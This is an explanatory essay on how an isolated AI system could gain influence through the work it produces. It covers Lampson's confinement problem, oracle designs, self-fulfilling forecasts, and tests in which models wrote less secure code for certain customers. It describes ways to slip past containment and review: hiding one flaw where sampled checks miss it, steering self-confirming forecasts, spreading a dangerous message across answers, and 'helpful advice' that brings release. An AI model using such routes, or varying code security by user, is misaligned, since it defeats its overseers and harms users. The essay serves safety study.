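# How an isolated AI system can gain influence through the work it produces

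## What isolation leaves open

An isolated AI system has no network access and no tools, and its only intended effect on the world is the output it gives people. Isolation is an old proposal for handling a powerful system whose goals nobody can vouch for. People would keep the machine in a sealed room, give it problems, and read its answers carefully. The literature calls this boxing, containment or confinement, and Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) treat these terms as synonyms in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*. They regard containment as a tool for testing a system while researchers work on more robust properties, such as a design that lets its makers find and fix its faults. They do not expect containment to be a long-term solution.

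An isolated AI system can still produce work that people pay for or use, such as code, forecasts, trades, proofs, designs, written content and advice. This work is the system's economic output, and all of it fits on a page or a disk. When an engineer installs the code or a manager follows the advice, something changes in the outside world, even though the system remains isolated. Any such route from an output to an outside event is an influence channel. If the change gives the system a lasting ability to shape later events, the system has gained leverage.

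Physical isolation usually takes the form of an air gap. *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Josefowitz, 2022), a message to a group that discusses security rules for issuers of web certificates, quotes a standard definition in which two systems have no physical connection and data crosses between them "only manually, under human control". Josefowitz wants a stricter definition, under which nobody can bridge the gap without tampering that leaves a physical trace, such as a cable where none belongs. An employee who deliberately carries a product out of the room leaves no such trace, because this involves no tampering.

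### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists faced a version of this problem long before there were powerful AI systems to isolate. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program, called the service, on private data. The service may be proprietary, so the customer may not be able to read its code to find out what it does. The confinement problem is how to prevent the service from passing information to anyone except its caller.

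Two of the three kinds of leak Lampson identified are storage channels and covert channels. Storage channels are files and similar records that the service can write and another program can read, either at the same time or later. Even a file lock can carry information, because the service can open or close the file and a second program can test whether it is open, learning one bit from each test. Covert channels are features of the machine that were not meant to carry information. For example, a service can vary its mix of computing and disk use, and a program running alongside can read the pattern from changes in the system's speed. Such a channel is noisy and may be very slow, but suitable coding can get a message through as long as the service has any effect on the system.

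The third kind is the legitimate channel, and Lampson's example is the bill for using a service. The service's owner needs a copy to collect payment, so the customer cannot abolish the bill, and the service can hide the customer's private data in the amount. The last two digits of a price can take a hundred values, enough to encode six bits. Lampson estimates that restricting the format of bills reduces the capacity to a few bits or tens of bits, but reducing it to zero takes more far-reaching measures.

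Under total isolation, a confined program makes no calls on any other program. This rule would stop every leak, provided that the program also keeps no memory from one job to the next. Lampson thought the rule quite impractical, because a program calls on the operating system whenever it reads a file, and even sharing the processor counts as an implicit call.

The alternative for legitimate and covert channels is masking, which means the customer determines everything that goes into them. For a legitimate channel such as the bill, the customer calculates the amount from a published price list, and the service may refuse the job if the amount is wrong. For covert channels, the operating system has to enforce the customer's specification, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating spurious disk traffic. A customer who can tolerate some leakage may settle for a cap on the capacity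 of the covert channels, which takes fewer resources.

Masking a bill works because the customer can compute the correct bill independently. The product can't be masked in the same way, because a buyer who could determine the content of a forecast or a proof in advance would have no reason to order it. Lampson's definition exempts the product, since a confined service may still tell its caller anything. The rules cover every path except the product, so an isolated AI system can still gain influence through the product when all the other paths are closed.

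### When bad work leaves no evidence

Lampson's service can injure its customer in two ways. It can leak, or "it may not perform as advertised". Lampson saw no general technical remedy for the second injury short of program certification, meaning a demonstration that the program does what its specification requires. But he found some comfort in the fact that bad work leaves the customer holding incorrect outputs, which can support a claim for restitution, whereas a leak generally gives no sign that it has happened. He then set bad work aside and wrote about leaks.

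Economic output mainly raises the problem that Lampson set aside. Someone who buys code or advice from an isolated system may worry a little about leaked secrets, but more about whether the work is what it appears to be. The buyer then relies heavily on the evidence that faulty work leaves behind, and that evidence helps only under conditions that the 1973 note had no need to spell out.

The customer must be able to recognise an incorrect output. In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, which rereads Lampson for AI agents, Schroeder de Witt (2026) imagines a customer who lacks the skill to check that a bill is exactly right and can judge only whether it looks plausible. Many buyers of expert work are already in this position. An output can also be correct in every respect the customer tests and still do something the customer doesn't test for. For example, a lock that opens for a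 second key as well as its owner's would pass every test the owner is likely to run.

Chance also hides bad work. A failed forecast looks the same whether the forecaster was careless, unlucky or dishonest, and people can tell which only from a long record. Some outputs change the result by which people would judge them, as when a published warning about a bank leads depositors to withdraw their money. Evidence that appears after an irreversible decision is of little use to the person who made it, because compensation requires a loss that money can repair and an owner who is still around to pay.

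### Channel and intent

These gaps in the evidence can exist even if the system is not trying to deceive anyone. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that poorly specified objectives, unexpected generalisation and unsafe institutional incentives can all produce dangerous behaviour without malice. They count a human who acts on a system's output as one of its channels of influence, alongside software tools and organisational workflows, and add that cognitive ability does not by itself confer economic or political power. A system gains that power through its channels. Whether a channel exists therefore depends on the arrangement around the system: who acts on the output, how soon, and after what checks. It is much harder to establish whether the system tries to exploit the channel, which is a fact about the trained model.

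A check that works well against careless mistakes can be nearly useless against deliberate flaws. Suppose a reviewer picks 5 per cent of a system's deliveries at random and recognises any flaw in them. If a careless system has left flaws in sixty deliveries, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 per cent, and one catch is enough to prompt a search through the rest. A system that aims at a particular effect may need only one flaw. The reviewer then has a 5 per cent chance of finding it, and less if the system can predict which deliveries will be reviewed.

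Schroeder de Witt draws a similar contrast between ordinary and strategic programs that leak data. An ordinary program does not select which parts of a customer's record to leak by how damaging they are. A strategic program can use all of a narrow channel to send the one fact that does the most harm, such as whether a person is likely to default on a loan, and that fact may fit in a single bit. A cap on leaked bits therefore limits the harm only if the sender is not strategic, the sender and receiver lack the shared conventions to settle on a harmful fact, or the cap is too tight for even the most harmful fact available.

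That argument assumes a receiver outside who knows how to read the signal. Economic output can have an effect without one. The buyer of a flawed design only has to build it, and need not know that there is anything to decode. In this respect, a product is an easier channel to use than Lampson's bill, which needs an accomplice to read it.

### Three routes to leverage

An output can bring lasting influence through an artefact, through what people believe, or through the position that a system comes to occupy.

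The artefact route covers flaws and side effects in things that people go on using, such as a weakness in a program, a hidden property of a design, or a skew in data that will train a later model. The artefact keeps working after the conversation that produced it has ended, and it may be used in places the system could never reach. Investigators can still examine it afterwards if somebody kept a copy.

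Changed beliefs and decisions are harder to examine. The system produces advice, analysis or a forecast, and a person lends, hires, invests or votes differently because of it. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that even a text-only interface gives a system indirect influence when people rely on its recommendations. The text may survive, but the person made the decision and usually had other reasons for it too. Determining what the text contributed requires working out what the person would have done without it.

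Resources and dependence accumulate more slowly. An isolated system cannot hold a bank account, but revenue from its work can pay for more computers and more copies, and give its owner a reason to keep it running. Customers who rely on it may stop training people who could do the work instead. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how individually reasonable decisions to delegate can together weaken the institutions through which people challenge or revise such arrangements. They add that dependence alone is not a loss of control, since people often delegate work and keep the means to take it back. Unlike other routes, this one requires no bad output. A system can become hard to replace by performing as advertised for years, without ever producing the dissatisfied customer Lampson describes.

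AI developers already plan around some of these routes. In a 2026 risk report, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the threat that models used heavily by powerful organisations, for example to write large amounts of critical code, could influence decisions for the worse or insert security vulnerabilities. Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, lists the eight pathways to sabotage that Anthropic considered for its model Claude Opus 4.6. They include backdoors in code to help future misaligned models, poisoned training data, and sabotaged decisions within major governments. Two of the eight, a model copying itself out of the company and an unauthorised deployment persisting inside it, require access to machines. The other six could in principle happen through work that people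 accept and use. Because these models are not isolated, the list shows what a careful developer worries about but doesn't show that an isolated system has ever gained influence this way.

### Safe but useless

If the product is always a channel, it may be impossible to use an AI system and keep it isolated. The dispute is decades old. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) reports the engineer Eric Drexler's view that people could confine superhuman machines, examine their results and use them safely. Vinge disagreed. He asked the reader to imagine being shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. He argued that over some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally bring about release, which makes the product itself the escape route.

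*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the philosopher David Chalmers's remark that a truly leakproof system "is impossible, or at least pointless". *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) formalizes the idea by defining a contained machine as a program that neither encodes nor entails a leak of classified information, in its workings or its outputs. If a machine is completely confined to a virtual world, every fact about the real world is classified, so the machine cannot help with any real problem.

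A more recent version appears in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI system whose computers are buried in a dozen metres of concrete is harmless but useless. Suppose instead that its developers let it talk to one person, Alice, in the hope of getting new technology. Alice will almost necessarily have to carry out steps she does not fully understand, since the aim is to build what no human could build alone. The system can then act in the world through her. According to the page, this does not depend on the system manipulating Alice, although Yudkowsky thinks a clever enough system could. The argument is that any channel wide enough to be useful is also wide enough to do harm, so whoever opens one loses the safety that isolation provided.

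Alice's failure to fully understand the plan removes the safety only if nobody can check useful output before acting on it, or restrict it tightly enough to exclude harmful versions. The page does assert that a superintelligence's output can't be checked. It compares verifying that such a system's invention does what it should "and nothing else" to trying to understand a machine from an advanced alien race with a motive to trick its examiners. But the page's general conclusion about boxed systems is not limited to superintelligence.

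*AGI Ruin*, an essay by Yudkowsky for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defends the premise at more length. He argues that a system that outperforms people in some domain considers options they would not think of, and that its outputs take effect in a world nobody fully understands, so people cannot tell by inspecting an output whether its consequences will be good. He gives the example of a thirteenth-century reader who, given a correct drawing of an air conditioner, still could not see why the air comes out cold. He concludes that humans cannot check any output that is "pivotal", his term for one powerful enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI.

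That last condition matters a great deal, because part of the essay's case against safe, limited uses is that they would not prevent another developer from causing a catastrophe later. Yudkowsky remarks that a sponge is also safe and prevents nothing. This may be a good objection to a plan for saving the world, but it doesn't affect whether a company can safely use a sealed system to find bugs or design a pump.

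In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, calls the premise that humans could not verify such outputs "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He argues that in practical research "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, John Wentworth traces most of his own disagreement with Christiano to this one point. He writes that if he assumed verifying solutions is generally easy, his picture of AI would mostly look like Christiano's.

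Both sides are partly right, because verification involves two tasks that differ greatly in difficulty. Checking that a pump moves the promised volume of water is easier than designing the pump. It is much harder to check that the pump does nothing else, because that requires searching through everything it might do, and a designer with something to hide will have chosen where to hide it. Christiano's generalisation draws on ordinary research and development, where colleagues make mistakes but seldom do so deliberately. It is strongest for work that can be checked directly, such as a formal proof, and weakest for advice whose merit depends on events years away.

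The other way out of the dilemma is to narrow the output. An output filter blocks, narrows or alters an output before anyone acts on it. Lampson's restricted bill is an early example, and oracle designs, which confine a system to answering questions, can go as far as allowing only one number or one word. For their heaviest grade of containment, Babcock and colleagues similarly propose channels that cannot carry a message complex enough to manipulate its reader. Such a filter reduces what a system can attempt, but neither it nor a stronger wall makes the remaining answer true. *Containment Verification* (2026) proposes mathematical guarantees for the boundary around an AI system, but those guarantees do not cover truthfulness or resistance to persuasion. A loan officer who receives only "approve" or "decline" is not exposed to persuasive prose or hidden code, but if the officer always follows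 the answer, the system still decides who gets the loan.

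## An oracle that forecasts company profits

A profit forecast is a single number, but it can change the company's profit because investors and customers may act on it. This makes profit forecasting a good test case for oracles.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined several ways of controlling an oracle and found considerable difficulties even with such a narrow design. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, addressed the part of the problem that better isolation cannot solve. They assume that the isolation is perfect and the system is as dangerous as it could be. In their model, the oracle is an arbitrarily intelligent agent that maximises its reward. At least one of its possible outputs would eventually lead to its release, which brings the highest reward available. An ordinary oracle would therefore give an answer that leads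 to its release, whatever the question was.

One proposed remedy is a counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only for answers that nobody reads. Another is a low-bandwidth oracle, which can choose only from a short list of answers.

### A reward for unread answers

Switching the oracle off before anyone reads its answer would remove its incentive to manipulate the reader. If it never received a reward, though, it would have no incentive to be right either. The counterfactual oracle gets round this by hiding a small, random share of its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke call each such case an erasure event, E. When an erasure occurs, no human ever sees the answer. An automatic system records it, waits for the real outcome and scores the answer against it. When no erasure occurs, the oracle receives nothing and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. The reward is therefore

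R = I_E S(F, o)

where F is the quantity in question, such as next year's profit, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a scoring rule. I_E equals 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 if it does not.

The scoring rule must be proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the expected value of F. One example is the negative squared error, −(F − o)². A forecaster who thinks profits of 4 and 8 are equally likely loses 4 points on average by answering 6, the expected value, and 8 points on average by answering 8.

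Because of the factor I_E, only erased answers affect the reward, so the oracle's best answer becomes E(F | E), the expected profit given that nobody reads the forecast. An unread answer cannot affect the profit, so the oracle can't improve its score by changing the outcome. An answer designed to trick a reader into releasing the system gets no reward if someone reads it, and probably a poor score if nobody does.

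*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) reaches the same conclusion by diagramming causes and effects. If a stock forecaster is scored after people have traded on its forecast, a causal path runs from the forecast through the market to the reward. The forecaster might predict that a stock will be worth nothing in a week. If people trust it enough, the company may quickly go bankrupt, and the forecaster receives full reward for being right. In the diagram of the counterfactual oracle, the reward depends on a parallel world in which nobody reads the forecast, so that path disappears. The oracle then has no incentive to influence the market, although a forecast that people read still influences it.

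### Twenty-six fictional companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke measured this remaining influence in a small experiment. They trained a simple neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the forecasts, the companies' profits are 25, 24 and so on down to 0. If people see a company's forecast, its profit becomes 0.7 times that baseline plus 0.6 times the forecast. The network learned only from erased forecasts, and its error fell to zero on those but not on published ones.

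For the company with a baseline profit of 6, the trained network forecasts 6. Investors read the forecast, and the profit comes out at 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The forecast would have been exactly right if nobody had read it, but because investors did, it is 1.8 too low. Every published forecast is too low by 30 per cent of the company's baseline profit.

Raising every profit by 30 per cent leaves the ranking of companies unchanged, so it does no harm to an investor who only wants to know which company will earn most. But an investor who has to name a price, and sets it at ten times annual profit, would use the forecast of 6 to value the company at 60 when its actual profit of 7.8 supports 78. That investor could find the pattern in past forecasts and privately multiply new ones by 1.3. Publishing the corrected forecast, however, would change the profit again. Announcing 7.8 produces a profit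 of 8.88, and announcing 8.88 produces about 9.53. Repeated corrections approach the one forecast that is still true after publication. For a baseline b of 6, that forecast solves p = 0.7b + 0.6p, so 0.4p = 4.2 and p = 10.5.

A forecaster penalized for squared error, measured after publication, would settle on a forecast of 10.5. The forecast would be accurate, but 4.5 of the 10.5 would exist only because of the forecast. Customers could not tell from the forecaster's record of accuracy how much came from this effect and how much from real insight into the company.

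Researchers call this performative prediction. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a repeating cycle in which developers fit a model to the world, its deployment changes the world, and they have to fit it again. This can happen without anyone manipulating anything. In an experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 people faced the same choice in five rounds, and after each round they saw what an AI had predicted and what they had chosen. The AI's accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent, although its method of predicting never changed. The participants had adapted to the predictions, but an observer who looked only at the results could easily conclude that the AI had improved.

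### Scores that depend on published forecasts

In the company example, only one forecast would be accurate once published, so a forecaster that aims for accuracy after publication has only one option. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a case with three. A newspaper's AI publishes the probability that a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the figure when deciding whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent would each be accurate once published. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a standard proper rule, the forecasts of 10 and 90 per cent earn the same expected score, and 60 per cent earns less. The score therefore gives the system no reason to prefer 10 per cent to 90, although 10 is better for the bank, and some other feature of the system determines which one it publishes.

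Proper scoring rules can also stop rewarding accuracy. In the company example, the negative squared error is 2Fo − o² − F², where F is the profit and o is the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that the oracle has no influence over F², so a rule without that term leads to the same answer. This is correct if nobody reads the forecast, and with a baseline of 6, both versions are highest at 6. After publication, though, F becomes 4.2 + 0.6o, and the shorter rule gives a score of 8.4o + 0.2o², which keeps rising as the forecast rises. A forecaster scored by that rule would announce the largest profit it could, however far that was from the truth.

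Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that, for any strictly proper scoring rule, the highest-scoring forecast in some situations does not confirm itself, even though exactly one self-confirming forecast exists. In their simulations of simple cases, errors of more than 5 to 10 per cent were common. Retraining on each new outcome, as if the forecast had no effect on it, works better and under suitable conditions leads to a self-confirming forecast. Which one it reaches depends on accidents such as the starting point rather than on the score.

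A system could start steering outcomes in this way without anyone intending it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several possible causes. A model might learn to search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. A model trained only on historical data might behave differently when it can influence the outcome. Competition could also select for steering, which matters most to a business that sells forecasts. Customers who keep whichever forecaster proves accurate will tend to keep one that makes self-fulfilling forecasts, regardless of what its training rewarded.

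### A short list of allowed answers

People read every answer from a low-bandwidth oracle, but the oracle can only choose from a list of answers that its makers believe are safe. If no answer on the list leads to its release, the oracle can't improve its chances of release by choosing one answer over another. This restricts the oracle's output much as Lampson restricted the format of a bill.

Bits measure how much choice the list leaves the system. An answer from a list of n can carry up to log₂ n bits, which is one bit for a yes-or-no answer and about 9 for one name from 500 stocks. A program of fifty lines of forty characters each is 16,000 bits as plain text and still thousands after compression. The number of bits measures how many different messages the system can choose from, and so how precisely it could aim at an effect, but not how large the effect would be, as the loan officer's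 one-word answers showed. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones. The estimate is the weak point of this proposal, because the length depends on what the readers already know and are ready to do.

An oracle that names one stock on each of 250 trading days conveys about 2,240 bits in total, enough for a small program. A system optimizing for its total reward over many questions could give a series of answers that are dangerous in combination, even if each is harmless alone. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore insist on a separate reward for each question, which the system receives before the next question begins.

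Using several oracles doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose the makers are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but they want to ask a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They might have one oracle supply the first five bits and another the last five. Each oracle has only 32 possible messages, and the makers can examine all of them. But the reader receives one of 1,024 combinations, which the makers haven't examined, and a combination could be unsafe even if each half is safe on its own.

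If both oracles are rewarded only after their answers are combined, each can gain by supplying its part of a dangerous message. The makers can prevent this by checking the first oracle's half of the answer, rewarding that oracle and shutting it down before they start the second one. Checking the first half separately is often impractical for forecasts. The first five bits might narrow 1,024 stocks to a group of 32, but nobody can confirm that the best stock is in that group until the forecast period is over, when the other five bits are no longer useful.

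Self-confirming forecasts are also a problem for the low-bandwidth oracle, because people read all its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the best answer if the oracle gave no answer is still the best once the oracle gives it. The worst questions are ones where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

The fictional companies show how easily a question can fail this test. Suppose the oracle names the company it expects to earn most, and readers' response raises that company's profit by 30 per cent, as it would if the oracle had published the company's baseline as its forecast. Naming the company with the highest baseline raises its profit from 25 to 32.5. Naming the company with a baseline of 20 instead raises its profit to 26, which is still more than the 25 the top company earns when it isn't named.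 Any of the six companies with baselines from 20 to 25 would finish first if the oracle named it.

For a similar question about stocks, Armstrong and O'Rourke give a reward that runs from 1 for the best performer down to 0 for the worst. With this reward, the system could name any of the six companies and receive the full reward, which leaves it a free choice of about 2.6 bits. If the reward were the named company's profit, the system would earn the most only by naming the true leader. The possible answers and the readers are the same in both cases, so whether the question is safe depends on the reward formula.

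### Who scores the unread answers

An automatic system has to score the counterfactual oracle's erased answers, so the question must be about something that system can measure without help. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answers are useful only if, after an erasure, somebody tests the treatment and the result reaches the scoring system. Company profits suit the design because companies publish them anyway.

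Erasures are also expensive, because the owner pays for forecasts it never sees. If erasures hide one answer in a hundred, the system needs about 50,000 questions to get 500 erased answers to learn from, although a single erasure can cover several questions.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an oracle that doesn't need real erasures. In counterfactual planning, a system works out the best action in a model that deliberately differs from the real world, then takes that action in the real world. Holtman's oracle picks the answer that would be most accurate if its users saw a blank screen, then shows them that answer. This makes the task harder for the part of the system that learns how the world works, because it has to predict how people react to a blank screen without ever observing this. Holtman suggests learning from occasions when people received an answer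 to some other question, since that answer gave them no information about the current one.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) puts the same hypothetical into the question, asking for the probability of an event assuming someone deletes the answer immediately. It warns that if a hypothetical contradicts the training data, the probability is undefined and any number could appear valid. It also proposes running a second copy of the system to judge whether showing people the answer would cause harm.

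Asking the question again undermines the counterfactual oracle. An owner whose forecast has been erased still needs one and may ask a second oracle. If the first oracle anticipates this, it forecasts the profit in a world where people read the second oracle's answer. In the company example, the second oracle would publish 6, the profit would be 7.8, and the first oracle would forecast 7.8 instead of 6. The first oracle's forecast then depends on the second oracle's influence.

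A careful owner can avoid asking the oracle twice, but can't stop the public from reading a competitor's forecasts. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, doubt that an oracle could be the only one of its kind, because building one would suggest that others could exist too. In a market with several forecasters, people can still read other AI forecasts even if nobody reads this oracle's.

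### Forecasts for people who will read them

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, makes the simpler objection that anyone who has read the answer knows the assumption behind it is false. If the outcome depends on what readers believe, the counterfactual forecast describes the wrong world. Heitzig is concerned that when several answers would be self-confirming, a capable system could choose among them to bring about outcomes it prefers. He does not regard the forecast's influence itself as a fault, since people consult an oracle to act on its answers.

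Heitzig's solution is to report a range, set by a rule that leaves the system no choice. The range must be self-consistent, which for an interval means that the outcome falls inside it whichever part readers act on, and it must be no wider than this requires. Heitzig proves that a smallest such range always exists. For a simple question, it runs from the outcome when readers are given no information to the self-confirming forecast that repeated correction would reach, provided that a higher forecast never lowers the outcome and a range provokes no reaction more extreme than the single values in it would. For the company with a baseline of 6, with profits rescaled to fit his theorem, the range is 6 to 10.5. Readers who act on 6 produce 7.8 and readers who act on 10.5 produce 10.5, so both outcomes lie within the range.

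An investor may find a range less useful than a single number, and the range can be very wide. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and forecasts of 10, 80 and 90 per cent would each be self-fulfilling. The smallest self-consistent answer includes 10 per cent but leaves out the other two, because the chance of success with no forecast is 40 per cent and repeatedly correcting the forecast from there lowers it. A version that treats all three alike gives a range of 10 to 90 per cent, which would be little help to her in deciding whether to give up her job.

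A reader can ask for a separate forecast for each possible decision, so that each forecast takes the reader's response as given, but the forecaster can still influence which decision the reader takes. Hudson repeats an example in which one option has a 50 per cent chance of success and another has 25 per cent. If the forecaster reports both chances honestly, the reader picks the better option. Its outcome is hard to predict, so the forecaster's expected score under the logarithmic rule is about −0.69. If the forecaster instead claims that the better option has only a 20 per cent chance, the reader picks the other one, and the expected score rises to about −0.56.

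Hudson's remedy is to ask two or more forecasters and reward each one with its own score minus the average score of the others. Steering the reader towards a more predictable option then raises every forecaster's score equally, so no forecaster's reward increases. He proves that in equilibrium the reader can identify and take the best option. Training on this objective also reduced manipulation in a toy environment. The main proof assumes that every forecaster has the true probabilities, which would rarely hold for company profits.

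### Whether the reward is the system's goal

The analysis so far assumes that the oracle cares only about its reward. Everitt and colleagues call an agent's utility "a kind of fiction" when all its learning takes place before deployment. The finished system then receives no reward, so the analysis predicts its behaviour only if it still acts as though it did. Training might instead produce a system that also cares about something in the outside world. If erasures hide one answer in a hundred, only that answer counts towards the score, and such a system could use the other ninety-nine to influence readers. The formula R = I_E S(F, o) defines what the makers reward, but it doesn't guarantee that the system values only that.

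Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to prevent outside goals from forming. They propose to "train the AI within the box", whereas oracle researchers have usually tried to contain a finished superintelligence. Their predictor learns to estimate the probabilities that a fixed body of data supports. The effects of its published answers don't influence that training or the choice between versions of the model. If publishing any one of several forecasts would make it come true, separate code chooses between them by written rules that people can audit.

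Under the safety theorem of Bengio and colleagues, the probability of training a dangerous predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error before training begins, and C_bad is the most that training can multiply such a share. They argue that both should be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors or very large ones, and training gives no direct signal that rewards such errors. They accept that a hidden goal could still arise inside the network, but expect this to be rare for the same reason. The argument does not cover a single, slightly skewed forecast about one company or bank, which may be enough to start a bank run.

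### Longer answers

Most work that people pay for, such as code, designs and reports, is much longer than a forecast, so the low-bandwidth oracle can't produce it. The counterfactual oracle has no limit on length and could in principle write software. After an erasure, an automatic system would run the program on a set of tests and score the results, and no human would see the code. But two programs that pass the same tests earn the same reward, even if one contains a weakness that the tests miss, so the reward gives the system no reason to prefer either. A program of a few thousand bits leaves the system far more room than the six names it could choose freely between in the company example.

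## Code whose security depends on who asked for it

People who order a program usually reveal something about who will use it. An AI model should handle passwords and private records with the same care whoever the customer is. Since late 2025, several groups have tested this by asking models for identical programs and changing only the description of the customer. They looked for vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could use to steal data or take control of the software.

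Isolating a model does not protect against this kind of weakness, because the model can still have influence through the flawed programs that developers install. Many of the models in these tests are open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them privately. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It*, a post for the AI company Hirundo, notes that private hosting makes no difference, since the flaws are in the programs the model writes.

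### Political words in the prompt

The security company CrowdStrike published the first of these tests in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). Its researchers tested DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, on 50 coding tasks. They varied one sentence in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the task. The plain version told the model that it generates code, and others added a customer, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. Every model in the study received 30,250 prompts, covering 121 versions of the sentence and five attempts at each combination of sentence and task. A second language model then graded the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).

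With the plain sentence, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 per cent of the time. When the sentence mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate rose by 43 per cent, to 27.2 per cent. References to the Uyghurs and to Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. In one case, the researchers asked for a web app for a Uyghur group. The model built a sign-up form and an administrator's panel, but the app didn't check who was logged in, so anyone could open the panel. Its apps for a football fan club had much less serious flaws.

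Each version of the sentence produced 250 answers, so the Tibet result amounts to about 20 extra vulnerable programs. Of the 120 altered sentences compared with the plain one, about six would pass the usual 5 per cent significance threshold by chance alone. But the significant results cluster around topics that the Chinese government restricts, which makes chance a less convincing explanation.

The grading is another source of uncertainty. A human graded 85 of the answers, and the AI judge was 91 per cent accurate at identifying vulnerable code. Random mistakes would tend to hide a real gap, but a judge that was harsher on code mentioning Tibet could create one. The LessWrong user gersonkroiz tried and failed to reproduce the Tibet result, though CrowdStrike had left out design details that may matter. A commenter who read the DeepSeek answers from that attempt thought the model was writing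 "wildly insecure code all the time", with or without political words.

### The same program for a different customer

Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) tested how AI models' coding work changes when they are told it is for the US government. In May 2026, Booz Allen, a large US government contractor, compared four Chinese models with one American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The models did eight tasks, such as building an internal administration console, adding a feature to an existing program, or finding ten planted flaws. The wording of each task stayed the same, but the system prompt had 27 versions. One version named no customer, and the others added phrases such as "for a United States federal agency".

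The main chart compares each model's vulnerability score when the customer is a US federal agency with its score when no customer is named. A second chart shows refusal rates on mock government tasks that touch on subjects sensitive in China.

| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US agency | Refusals on sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
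| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | −18% | 2% |

Booz Allen (2026) says in its press release that three of the four Chinese models produced "significantly more vulnerable code" for the US government. One of the three is DeepSeek, with a change of 5 per cent, and neither chart has error ranges to show whether a change of that size is just noise. The results also don't divide neatly by country. Kimi had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five models, below Claude's, as Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* notes. Claude's code changed with the customer almost as much as MiniMax's did, but it was less vulnerable for the agency, so if that change is real, Claude's ordinary users received the weaker code.

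The samples behind these percentages may be small. The technical appendix to Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* reports 3,389 test runs, while the main report gives "more than 2,800". Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of the runs for vulnerabilities. An even split across five models and 27 settings would leave seven or eight programs for each combination of model and setting, although the researchers repeated key tests up to 15 times.

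Booz Allen attributes the missing 70 per cent to refusals. But even on the deliberately sensitive tasks, the five refusal rates average only 35 per cent, so there were probably other exclusions too. The appendix also states that every Chinese model always refused the China-related version of its paired tasks, which seems inconsistent with DeepSeek's refusal rate of 8 per cent. Refusals can distort a comparison even if the researchers count them correctly. If a model refuses an agency's simple requests but completes its complicated ones, its programs for that agency will have more flaws on average, even if naming the agency doesn't make the code for any given task worse.

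Some tests replaced the short phrase with a longer description of the user, and these descriptions differed in more than nationality. The neutral user was a senior engineer with no other background given. The American user worked on classified systems at a defence contractor, had to meet government security standards and took pride in "hardened, production-grade code". The Chinese user was an engineer who worked in telecommunications under Chinese security standards. Booz Allen added an engineer working under US telecommunications standards to match the Chinese one, but comparing the American defence worker with the neutral user still mixes the effect of nationality with that of explicit security advice.

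The main chart avoids that problem by using the short phrase, but it still compares a US agency with no customer. A model might write differently for any government, or for any named organisation. The 27 settings include a Chinese government agency and a football fan club. Their scores could help separate these explanations, but the published charts don't show them. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told Fox News that the prompts were unnatural and that the evidence did not support causal claims about Chinese models as a class. Booz Allen replied that introducing specific context is standard practice in such evaluations.

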